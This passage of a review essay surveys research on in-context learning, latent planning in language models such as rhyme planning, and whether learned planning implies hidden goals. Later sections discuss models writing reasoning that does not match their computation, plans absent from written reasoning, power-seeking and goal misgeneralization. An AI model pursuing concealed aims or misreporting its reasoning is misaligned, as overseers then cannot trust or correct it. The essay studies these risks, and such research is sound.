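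Deutch and colleagues also found a fault in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating the change, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output without examples is (1, 0, 0), and two unrelated influences add (0, 1.73, 0) and (0, 0, 1.73). The similarity of these changes is 0. After rescaling, the new outputs are (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87), so both changes now include −0.5 in the first coordinate, and the similarity rises to 0.25. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average similarity in the smaller GPT model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

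They then ran the comparison on untrained networks. Such networks can't learn in context, so any similarity they show can't come from a learned optimizer. The table gives averages of the scores for five of the tasks. The second measure is their corrected comparison of changes in attention weights.

| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
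|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference on the first measure, which removes most of the support that Dai and colleagues drew from that measure. Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained networks score at least as well as trained ones, but this overstates the results on the second measure, where the trained network has the highest average score, though still a low one, and leads on three of the five tasks.

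Information also flows differently in the two processes. In a forward pass, the examples can change a layer's output only through that layer and earlier ones, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all later layers. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of fine-tuning that follows the order of the forward pass. It reads a prediction from each layer, as the logit lens does, and updates the layer using only the error of that prediction. Over all six tasks, this raised the similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167 and that of attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. The variant also makes larger updates, which may explain part of the gain.

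These results count against the claim that in-context learning resembles ordinary fine-tuning layer by layer. They leave open whether a language model fits some smaller model inside a few of its layers, as the regression networks do.

### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent from the claim that training on text produces such weights. The regression studies support only the first claim, because they set the weights by hand or train the network on the same kind of task they test.

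Their main argument against the second claim is that a language model's answer can change considerably when someone rearranges the examples in the prompt. Gradient descent on all the examples at once would give the same result in any order, because it adds up the examples' contributions.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did, and that their order then affects the result. For example, the model y = wx might start with a weight of 0 and learn from the inconsistent examples (1, 2) and (2, 2) at a learning rate of 0.1. One step on both together gives w = 0.6. Separate steps give 0.52 in this order and 0.56 in the reverse order. Shen and colleagues tested such variants on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using ten orderings of eight news classification examples. In-context learning was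 still significantly more sensitive to order than these variants.

This rules out an exact match with the procedures they tested. It is weaker evidence against an approximate match, because a network that takes rough gradient steps and also uses word positions would depend on order too.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orders of the same prompt. But most pairs of fine-tuned models also had little overlap when the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of training. A low overlap with in-context learning is therefore hard to interpret.

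Fine-tuning also needed far more examples.

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning on 8 examples (%) | On 512 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 42 | 69 |
| Inference between sentences (CB) | 39 | 72 |
| Sentiment | 49 | 75 |
| Inference between sentences (RTE) | 36 | 65 |

Fine-tuning on 512 examples was about as accurate as in-context learning with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a task it already knows instead of learning it from the examples. They fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, which encourages overfitting when there are only eight, so a gentler procedure might have done better.

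If a language model contains a smaller model that it fits to the prompt, nobody knows where that smaller model is, so comparisons of this kind cannot cover every possibility. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or one late layer, and the results still differed from in-context learning. They could not test all the other subsets of weights.

They also object that the regression construction would leave more than 99.99 percent of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices at zero, while the real matrices are much denser. This argument is weaker because a network that stored the same information in different coordinates could perform the same computation with dense matrices.

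### An identity that holds for every network

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, express the effect of a prompt as a weight change without dropping the softmax. Let a be the attention layer's output for the last token without the context, and a_C its output with the context. The next layer multiplies this output by a matrix of weights W. The researchers look for a change ΔW that makes the network without the context produce the same result as the network with it:

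(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

The smallest such change is

ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, if W is the single row (2, 1), a is (1, 1) and a_C is (3, 2), then the layer outputs 3 without the context and 8 with it. The difference is 5 and ‖a‖² is 2, so ΔW is 5 × (1, 1) / 2 = (2.5, 2.5). The new row, (4.5, 3.5), gives 8 when applied to (1, 1). When W has more than one row, every row of ΔW is a multiple of a, so ΔW has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have.

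This identity holds for any context and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, as long as a is not zero. It also holds if a recurrent layer replaces attention, and even if the network ignores the labels in its examples or gets worse after reading them. The identity therefore can't show that training produced an optimizer.

Dherin and colleagues also write the weight change from each successive token as a step of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form is algebraic. Any sequence of numbers fits it if the loss can change at every step. The sequence 3, 5, 4 is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, first on the loss −2w, which moves w up by 2, and then on the loss w, which moves it down by 1. An observer can construct these losses only after seeing the sequence, so they are not an objective inside the network. Dherin and colleagues explain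 that the network never computes the weight change.

The change also depends on the token being processed. In the regression example, gradient descent moves w to 1.0, and that value is then used for every new input. In Dherin and colleagues' formula, a new last token generally needs a new ΔW. However, they fit a single fixed change to many inputs in a one-layer network trained on regression. The more inputs they used, up to 100, the better this change worked on inputs they had left out. This is stronger evidence of learning than the identity is, because there is no reason to expect a random network to predict more accurately after such a change.

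Their other informative result also depends on training. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples. All their experiments used regression, so none tested whether language models trained on text behave this way.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

The main rival explanation is that the model works out which familiar task the examples come from. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that documents tend to stick to a subject. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to infer that it is reading a biography. The same ability would help with a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then names Marie Curie. If the model infers that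 each name is followed by a nationality, it can answer "Polish" from what it already knows.

Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern a concept. A Bayesian predictor weights each concept by how well it explains the prompt:

p(answer) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose that, before seeing any examples, a model gives the concept "nationality" a probability of 30 percent and "occupation" 70 percent, and that each example is four times as likely under "nationality" as under "occupation". The probability of "nationality" rises to 63 percent after one example, 87 percent after two and 96 percent after three. The model's answers improve because it becomes more certain which known task applies, not because it has fitted a new function to the examples.

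They proved that such a predictor reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, if the right concept is among those in the training data and differs enough from the others. This holds even though prompts, unlike the training documents, jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, so it describes the ideal answers and not how a network computes them.

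In experiments with artificial text, both transformers and LSTMs learned in context, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Attention is therefore not necessary for in-context learning, which limits how much Dai and colleagues' argument can explain. Larger models also learned better in context even when they predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not explain.

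### When models memorise tasks and when they generalise

A Bayesian predictor's output depends on which tasks its prior includes. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare two such predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior includes only the tasks that appeared in training, while the generalizing predictor's prior includes every task that the process behind the training data could have produced.

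They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks of three kinds: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression and classification. The transformers' predictions came to match the memorizing predictor when there were few tasks and the generalizing one when there were many. With an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first generalized and later shifted towards memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data better but has to store every task. After N steps of training, the log odds in its favour are

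log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, which they estimate from how far its code and data can be compressed. If ΔK is 4 and the first term has reached 2, the log odds are −2, so the memorizing predictor gets 12 percent of the weight in the combined prediction. When further training raises the first term to 6, the predictor's weight rises to 88 percent.

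With only three fitted constants, this formula explained an average of 97 percent of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. Networks with wider feedforward layers memorised more readily. Text contains a huge variety of tasks, which should favour generalising, but large models may be penalised less for complexity, so it is unclear whether a language model would generalise or memorise.

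Like most of the regression work, the study is limited because it trained its networks on artificial tasks and compared only their outputs. If a network did compute the weights of the stored tasks, it would compare several candidates by how well they fit, which is closer to search than gradient descent on a single w is. It would still blend the candidates' predictions instead of selecting one, and nobody has shown that the network represents the candidates separately.

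The evidence on language models themselves is mixed. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites one study that finds their in-context learning consistent with Bayesian inference and another that finds it is not. The second study used data whose order carries no information. On such data, a Bayesian learner's predictions must stay the same on average as it sees more data sampled from those predictions, but the language models' predictions drifted. Their sensitivity to the order of examples is also a problem for the Bayesian account, at least where order should not matter.

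### A test with different predictions

The Bayesian account describes the answer a model reaches, and the gradient descent account describes how the model reaches it, so the two can agree. For example, if the hidden coefficients in a regression problem follow a normal distribution, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, which gradient descent can approximate closely. An experiment that tests one account against the other has to use cases where they predict different answers.

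Suppose researchers train a network on slightly noisy prompts from only two tasks, y = 3x and y = −x, and then give it examples of y = 2x, first with small inputs and then with larger ones. The table shows what each method would predict for the input 3, where the right answer is 6. The predictions are for noise with a variance of 1, a generalizing predictor with a prior variance of 1 for the coefficients, and one step of gradient descent from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1.

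| Method | After (1, 2) and (2, 4) | After (3, 6) and (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing predictor | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Generalizing predictor | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| One gradient step | 3.0 | 15.0 |

The memorizing predictor settles on y = 3x, the closer of the two tasks it memorized. The generalizing predictor gets more accurate with larger inputs because the signal is larger relative to the noise. The gradient step overshoots on large inputs, as von Oswald and colleagues' single attention layer did. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks moved between the memorizing and generalizing predictors' behavior as the number of training tasks changed.

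To run the test on a language model, researchers would need to know which tasks its training text contains. They could train a model on text with one kind of task removed, then give it examples of that task in a prompt. If it only recognises familiar tasks, more examples should not lead it to the right rule, unless it can assemble that rule from familiar tasks. If it fits a model to the examples, its answers should keep improving as examples are added. With numerical tasks, researchers could also use larger input values. If the answers overshot, Bayesian inference would be hard to defend as the explanation. If they didn't, gradient descent would still be possible, because a network might adapt its step size to the inputs.

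## Whether language models plan ahead without writing the plan down

A language model might prepare for words it has not written yet. Its activations can contain information about later words simply because the text is predictable. Training may also have led the model to compute things that are useful only for later words. Neither is enough for latent planning, which requires a representation of a later word to lead the model to write that word and also to shape the words before it.

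### Information about later words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict several tokens ahead from the activations at a single token of GPT-J-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights. Using activations from some layers, they could predict the model's later tokens with more than 48 percent accuracy.

A model's internal state can help predict a later word even if the model did nothing to prepare for that word. A model that has just read "Statue" in a text about New York may represent the monument in order to predict "of", and the same representation makes "Liberty" predictable. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such representations breadcrumbs. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one.

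Ordinary training can produce pre-caching, in which a model computes information at one token because it will help predict later ones. Later tokens read from earlier ones through attention, so training adjusts the computation at earlier tokens to reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues blocked this part of the training signal, a method they call myopic training. If a myopic model predicts nearly as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs (information computed to predict the next token that also happens to help with later ones) are enough for that level of performance.

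The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. A small transformer reads a stream of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current number, x. Occasionally it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating each sine when its number arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it makes the sum easy later. On the error scale used in the table, a network that always answers 0 would score 1.26.

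| How often the network needs the sum | Error after ordinary training | Error after myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| Always | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Probes found each number's sine in the ordinary network's activations after the first layer. The network learns to compute these sines even when the task requires the sum only 1 percent of the time, in which case about 90 percent of them never contribute to an answer (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

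On ordinary text, myopic training did little harm to small models such as GPT-2, so breadcrumbs seem to explain most of what Pal and colleagues found. The harm was no longer negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It finds that when a linear map uses Gemma 2's features to predict up to five tokens ahead, pre-cached features help less than those that serve the next token. But this result is an average over ordinary text, so a model that plans only in special cases, such as rhymes, could produce it too.

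The stored sines help compute a later answer but don't change what the network outputs in the meantime, so pre-caching would not count as latent planning.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning because the last word of a line must satisfy a constraint that is set before the model starts the line. The model could wait until the end of the line to find a word that rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

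Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises, without planning ahead. They trained a substitute with 30 million features for part of the network, much as Lin and colleagues did for a chess network, and traced which features led to each word. They then changed those features in the original model.

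In the main example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promote features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like".

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 percent of cases the line ended with the injected word. After a first line about falling raindrops, for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which fits the scene but doesn't rhyme with "fall". In the carrot poem,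 injecting "green" had an effect only at the line break.

These results meet both conditions for latent planning. The suppression result matters more than the injections because suppression removes a plan the model formed itself, whereas an injection shows only that the model can follow a plan when it has one.

The model also represents two candidates at once, and suppressing one makes the other more likely. This partly meets the criterion of comparing alternatives, but the experiments don't show that the model predicts how each line would turn out and then picks the better one. The choice could depend only on how strongly the sound and the subject activate each candidate.

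It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their substitute model may have missed these features in the others, or the original model may not always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

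### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism in the openly available Qwen-3 models, starting with a much shorter plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". The cases that need "an" are the informative ones, because most nouns take "a" and a model could usually be right without planning by always writing "a".

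The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a" over "an". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases where it was correct. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they knew the later word. In a similar test with "is" and "are", some of them could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

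Hanna and Ameisen then located features for the planned word. Switching these features off made successful models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them by five made failing models much better. This worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights too, so they seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct.

The "accountant" feature might raise the score of "an" directly, without any planning. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. Most of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

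The experiments on couplets gave less evidence of planning. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60 percent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the model used the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so those features influence the later word. But the model did not choose the words in between to lead up to the new rhyme. With the new sound still injected, it was as likely to end its original second line with the new rhyme as it was to end the line it had written under the intervention that way.

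In most couplets, the larger models seem to start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, they retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. The models had features for a specific upcoming word in only a small minority of couplets, often in phrases that need some setup, such as "in the night". Injecting these features into simple stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase leading up to the word, and larger models did this more often.

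### Whether small models plan rhymes

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen-3 models, and call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion weights upwards but weaker in small models.

To change a planned rhyme, researchers averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme and over 85 with another, then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the model's activations at a single token. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

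The intervention's effect on the rhyme would not by itself show planning. The intervention usually worked best at the last word of the first line, and a change there would also affect a model that uses that word only when it reaches the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the earlier words of the second line already made the rhyme more likely. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. Without the first line, there is nothing to rhyme with, but "Soaring above bathed in a golden" still makes "light" likely. In all the models, the completions matched the intended rhyme more often than chance.

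Hanna and Ameisen's test may have missed a small effect of this kind because they kept injecting the new sound while the model chose the last word, which could outweigh any help from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues' test doesn't require a plan for the whole line, since choosing "light" just before writing "golden" would be enough. In Gemma 2, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme's influence to the words in between, and these heads usually matter towards the end of the line. Both studies are therefore consistent with models often planning a few words ahead but seldom from the start of the line.

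Maar and colleagues changed the activations at the end of a question, which made all 23 models more likely to give a different answer. The choice between "a" and "an" shifted to match the new answer. This result agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's account of the mechanism but suggests that the mechanism appears in smaller models.

### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether other models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, linear probes predicted the next line's final word much better from the line break than from the tokens after it. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

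Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one token with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they did this in every layer.

| Model | Changed at the last word of the first line (%) | Changed at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

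Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30, the information it uses moves from the last word to the line break, mostly through five attention heads. In the other models, the probes had found information at the line break that the models did not use there. Size does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

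The results don't rule out a plan in the other models, because replacing everything stored at the last word replaces both the word and any plan stored with it. The sample was also small, with five pairs of poems and 20 continuations for each. Maar and colleagues found that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Ma and Rui did not test, also uses the line break, so the mechanism is not unique to one model.

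### How far ahead, and how many options

All these experiments begin with a guess about which later word matters. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid this by measuring how much a model's state before it answers has in common with its states later on. They compress each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes, then calculate the mutual information between an early code A and a later code B:

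I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If each code has two equally common values and the two codes always match, knowing one removes all uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes are independent, their mutual information is 0.

The task affects how far ahead the early states are informative. The shared information was concentrated near the next token when the models produced text from an artificial grammar, but extended further when they had to find a path. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only slightly less short-sighted.

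The models' states also contained information about correct continuations that the models did not write. Search would need such information, since a model can't compare options that it doesn't represent. But the measure is purely statistical, so it doesn't show that the model scores the unused options or that they affect its choice.

### Tic-tac-toe after reinforcement learning

Training on games that reward looking ahead might push a language model towards internal search. Nagar and Tan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* They used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play tic-tac-toe. After training, the models chose a best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models that had to answer in the same format did so in at most 8 percent.

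Training changed the models' activations less than their play. In the best model, it made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle layers, but the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, remained a weak feature that probes could read no better than before. The model's accuracy also fell from 73 to 44 percent when the prompt drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words.

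Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already in the prompt. This is plausible for these models, but only weak evidence against internal search in general. Tic-tac-toe has just 5,478 reachable positions, so a model can play fairly well without searching. Probing for particular future moves revealed the plans in Sokoban, but Nagar and Tan probed for concepts such as "must block" instead. They also probed the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning, so they would have missed a search that took place while it wrote.

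### Search in written reasoning

A language model that writes out its reasoning can search in the text, as the transformers that wrote out their graph searches did. This differs from latent planning, and researchers can study it by reading what the model wrote.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how language models plan in four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. They had 27 models play one another and collected 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 whose full reasoning was available. They then used GPT-5 to convert each text into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it.

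Models that wrote larger trees won more games. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B searched more and won more at a higher reasoning setting. The trees had an average maximum depth of only 1.8 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. An earlier study estimated a depth of 4 to 6 for people. After Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of first moves a model considered, search depth did not help predict its win rate.

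They then compared two ways of predicting a model's move from its tree. One used minimax on the whole tree, and the other scored only the position right after each candidate move. In the chess example from the beginning, the second method could favour the pawn capture even if the tree included the reply that traps the queen. The second method predicted the moves better for every model they analysed.

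To test this causally, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again.

| What they deleted | Moves that changed in the three models (%) |
|---|---|
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 |

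The written reasoning therefore affects the choice of move, but its deeper parts seem to matter little. However, a passage about a move's immediate effect may also state a conclusion drawn from the deeper analysis, and that conclusion would remain if the analysis were deleted. The study also covers only one game.

### Whether written reasoning makes internal search less important

If models can search in text, they may have little need to search within a single pass, where networks trained on graphs had trouble learning deep searches. On this view, the most capable planning will happen in text that people can read, and planning within a single pass will be limited to small choices such as writing "an" before "accountant".

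A search that a model writes out need not be the process that determines its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models then often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases, the model holds the answer internally before it writes the argument, and the argument leads up to it much as a line of verse leads up to a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler mismatch between a model's computation and its explanation in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit in parallel, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

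Both positions can be partly right. Chen and colleagues' deletions show that written reasoning often affects the decision, and nobody has found a long internal search in the language models discussed here. But even a short internal plan can matter if it determines the conclusion before the written reasoning starts. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that can plan this way could pursue an aim that does not appear in its written reasoning. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 but recommend monitoring for it because the ability grows with model size.

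How much a model plans may also depend on how it was trained. When a model learns to predict existing text, it sees the correct earlier words even where it would have chosen others. A model that would have written "a" is still trained to predict "accountant" after "an", so it is penalised little for poor planning. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output removes this help, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it may put more pressure on models to plan. Maar and colleagues found that models with further training to follow instructions generally scored higher on their planning measures than the same models without it. This fits the suggestion, but such training usually combines several methods, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

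## What learned planning shows about goals

One main reason AI safety researchers study learned planning is that a network might pursue an unstated aim. But a network can plan well without having any lasting aim.

### Plans, standards and objectives

Calling a network an "optimizer" conflates three things. A plan is a representation of future actions that influences what the network does now. A standard determines which of several plans the network follows. An objective, in the sense that matters most for safety, is something the network keeps working towards when circumstances change.

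Suppose a network solves mazes that each contain a red square and a blue square. It always plans the shortest route to its target, which is the red square in bright mazes and the blue square in dark ones. If the light goes out when it is halfway to the red square, it turns round and heads for the blue one. Someone who had studied its planner only in bright mazes would not have predicted this.

One could reply that the network has a single objective with two cases, "red when bright, blue when dark". The forum post *malign generalization without internal search* led to an argument about such descriptions. One participant found piecewise objectives natural and thought a fixed switch between them would be easy to interpret, but worried more about agents whose objective and planning keep changing each other, as seems to happen in people. The poster answered that a description full of special cases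 explains no more than the agent's source code would. An objective with two cases is still a useful summary and can be used to predict what the network will do, but one with hundreds may only list what the network has already done.

### What takes the place of an objective

| Network | What takes the place of an objective | Does the network represent it separately? | Can researchers exchange it and keep the planner? | Does it differ from the training objective? |
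|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | The target squares in the input | The targets, yes; the standard for choosing between paths, no | Not shown | Slightly: the choice between paths ignores the penalty per step |
| Chess policy network | Imitating the results of a search | Not found | Not shown | Some moves differ from the search's, but no rival objective is known |
| Regression transformer | Squared error on the examples in the prompt | No, the layers compute only its slope | Not shown | No conflict shown |
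| Language model writing a couplet | The rhyme word | Yes, as features | Yes, in 70 percent of 25 poems | No conflict shown |

The targets in Sokoban are part of the puzzle, so moving one gives the agent a new level, but the agent still does what training rewarded. Replacing its goal would mean making it push boxes onto some other kind of square, using the same path channels and extension kernels. The main experiments edited the agent's plans but did not change its targets.

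Leela's tree search is designed to find winning moves, but the policy network could match the search's move probabilities without representing winning anywhere. The network also has a value output that estimates the chance of winning, but the move scores do not depend on that output.

New examples change a regression transformer's answer, while its weights fix the choice of squared error. A language model's planned rhyme word is much easier to replace, but it guides the model only until the end of the line.

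Changing a network's goal may take more than one edit. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to decide which locations to explore first. If someone changed the goal but kept the old estimate, the search would still explore locations closer to the old goal first. A trained network probably has many shortcuts like this estimate that suit only the goal it was trained on.

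### How the researchers judge their own results

Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban agent as a "model organism", a simple case that researchers can study in detail. Their long-term aim is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They argue that work on mesa-optimizers had been mostly theoretical before they released their agent, partly because nobody had a clear example to examine.

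*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* claims that the agent it studies shows that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". It excludes regression transformers because fitting a line to examples is not agentic behaviour. It calls the difference between the agent's learned values and the training reward benign.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a member of the team, explained the motivation in an early talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*. He calls planning the most likely source of existential risk that needs no human intervention, though he thinks such risk is far from all existential risk. An AI with long-term goals would often find it useful to seize resources first, whatever its goals were. He planned to build toy networks with known rewards and test whether probes could recover those rewards. Planning was very easy to find in his first toy networks, and he came to consider them unrealistic.

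In the same talk he guessed that networks hold several candidate plans, each with an evaluation that a probe could read. In the Sokoban agent, however, the team found no separate score for a whole path. The agent is still a good model for studying how a network builds plans, but a weaker one for studying hidden goals, because its targets are visible and its one known departure from the reward is small.

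When the team released the agent, one forum reader doubted that it would behave as if it were maximising anything in general, and whether it does is still an open question.

Erik Jenner, the first author of the chess study, called its result scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for safety in a personal assessment. The usual safety arguments concern a general-purpose search with a compact, explicit objective that someone could replace with another. Jenner had not looked for such an objective in Leela and thought it unlikely to exist there. Leela's search, if it has one, would probably be full of rules that apply only to chess.

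A reader replied that an explicit objective might not be needed, because researchers could tell whether an AI was planning a coup if they could read the future actions that justify its present one. Jenner accepted that explicit objectives might matter less than he had suggested, but doubted that the method would carry over to other systems. Chess has simple, known rules, and researchers can use strong engines to find which later moves justify the present one. For an AI acting in the world, researchers may not know the real reason for even a single action.

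He also proposed a test that his own study would fail. If Leela were pursuing something that usually goes together with winning but is not the same, the experiments would have found the same future moves and not revealed the difference. The same objection applies to the reader's proposal. A planned move is informative when the move itself is alarming, as in a coup, but much less so when it would serve many different aims.

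Garriga-Alonso has since become more optimistic. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an essay published under the name agarriga, he argues that experience with language models has not supported the story of a mesa-optimizer with an arbitrary goal. He writes that reinforcement learning has mostly made the models better at following their developers' intentions, and that their written reasoning is largely honest. He says he is not fully convinced. His evidence comes from the behaviour and written text of models up to about 2025, so it cannot show which internal objective, if any, produced that behaviour.

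### From planning to a goal

A plan is directed at some outcome, so a network that plans has at least a temporary target. This does not mean that the target lasts, or that it can be inferred from the network's training.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that training does not check the objective behind a network's outputs. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes the resulting uncertainty with a "training-compatible goal set", the set of all reward functions for which the trained agent acts optimally in every training situation.

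In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end. Finding a planner inside the agent would not have helped to predict this, because the agent could have used a planner to pursue either goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) draws on earlier work to distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Some reward functions lead to the same best actions in every situation. Doubling every reward, for example, never changes which action is best, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless. Other reward functions agree only in the situations the agent has met, and their best actions can differ in a new one. If the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this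 goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the definition precise by requiring the agent to remain robustly capable in the new situations, which excludes agents that are merely confused.

An agent's target can also shift with cues irrelevant to its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. Probes could decode multi-step plans from its activations. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

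After the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a key, it collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent on the same grid without a key.

This does not mean that getting keys is one of the model's goals, because the instructions explained what keys and doors were, which may have made the key seem relevant. But it does show how hard it is to identify the goal of even a simple agent when both its instructions and its plans are available. Arghal and colleagues say that there is no established method for attributing goals to such agents.

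### Goals and harm without search

Conversely, failing to find a search inside a network does not establish that the network has no goal, partly because the method may have missed the search. This may have happened in the attempt to decode future chess boards.

The inference would fail even if researchers could rule out search completely. *malign generalization without internal search* imagines a program that lands a spacecraft on the Moon. In training, the landing pad is always red. The program has three rules:

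| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
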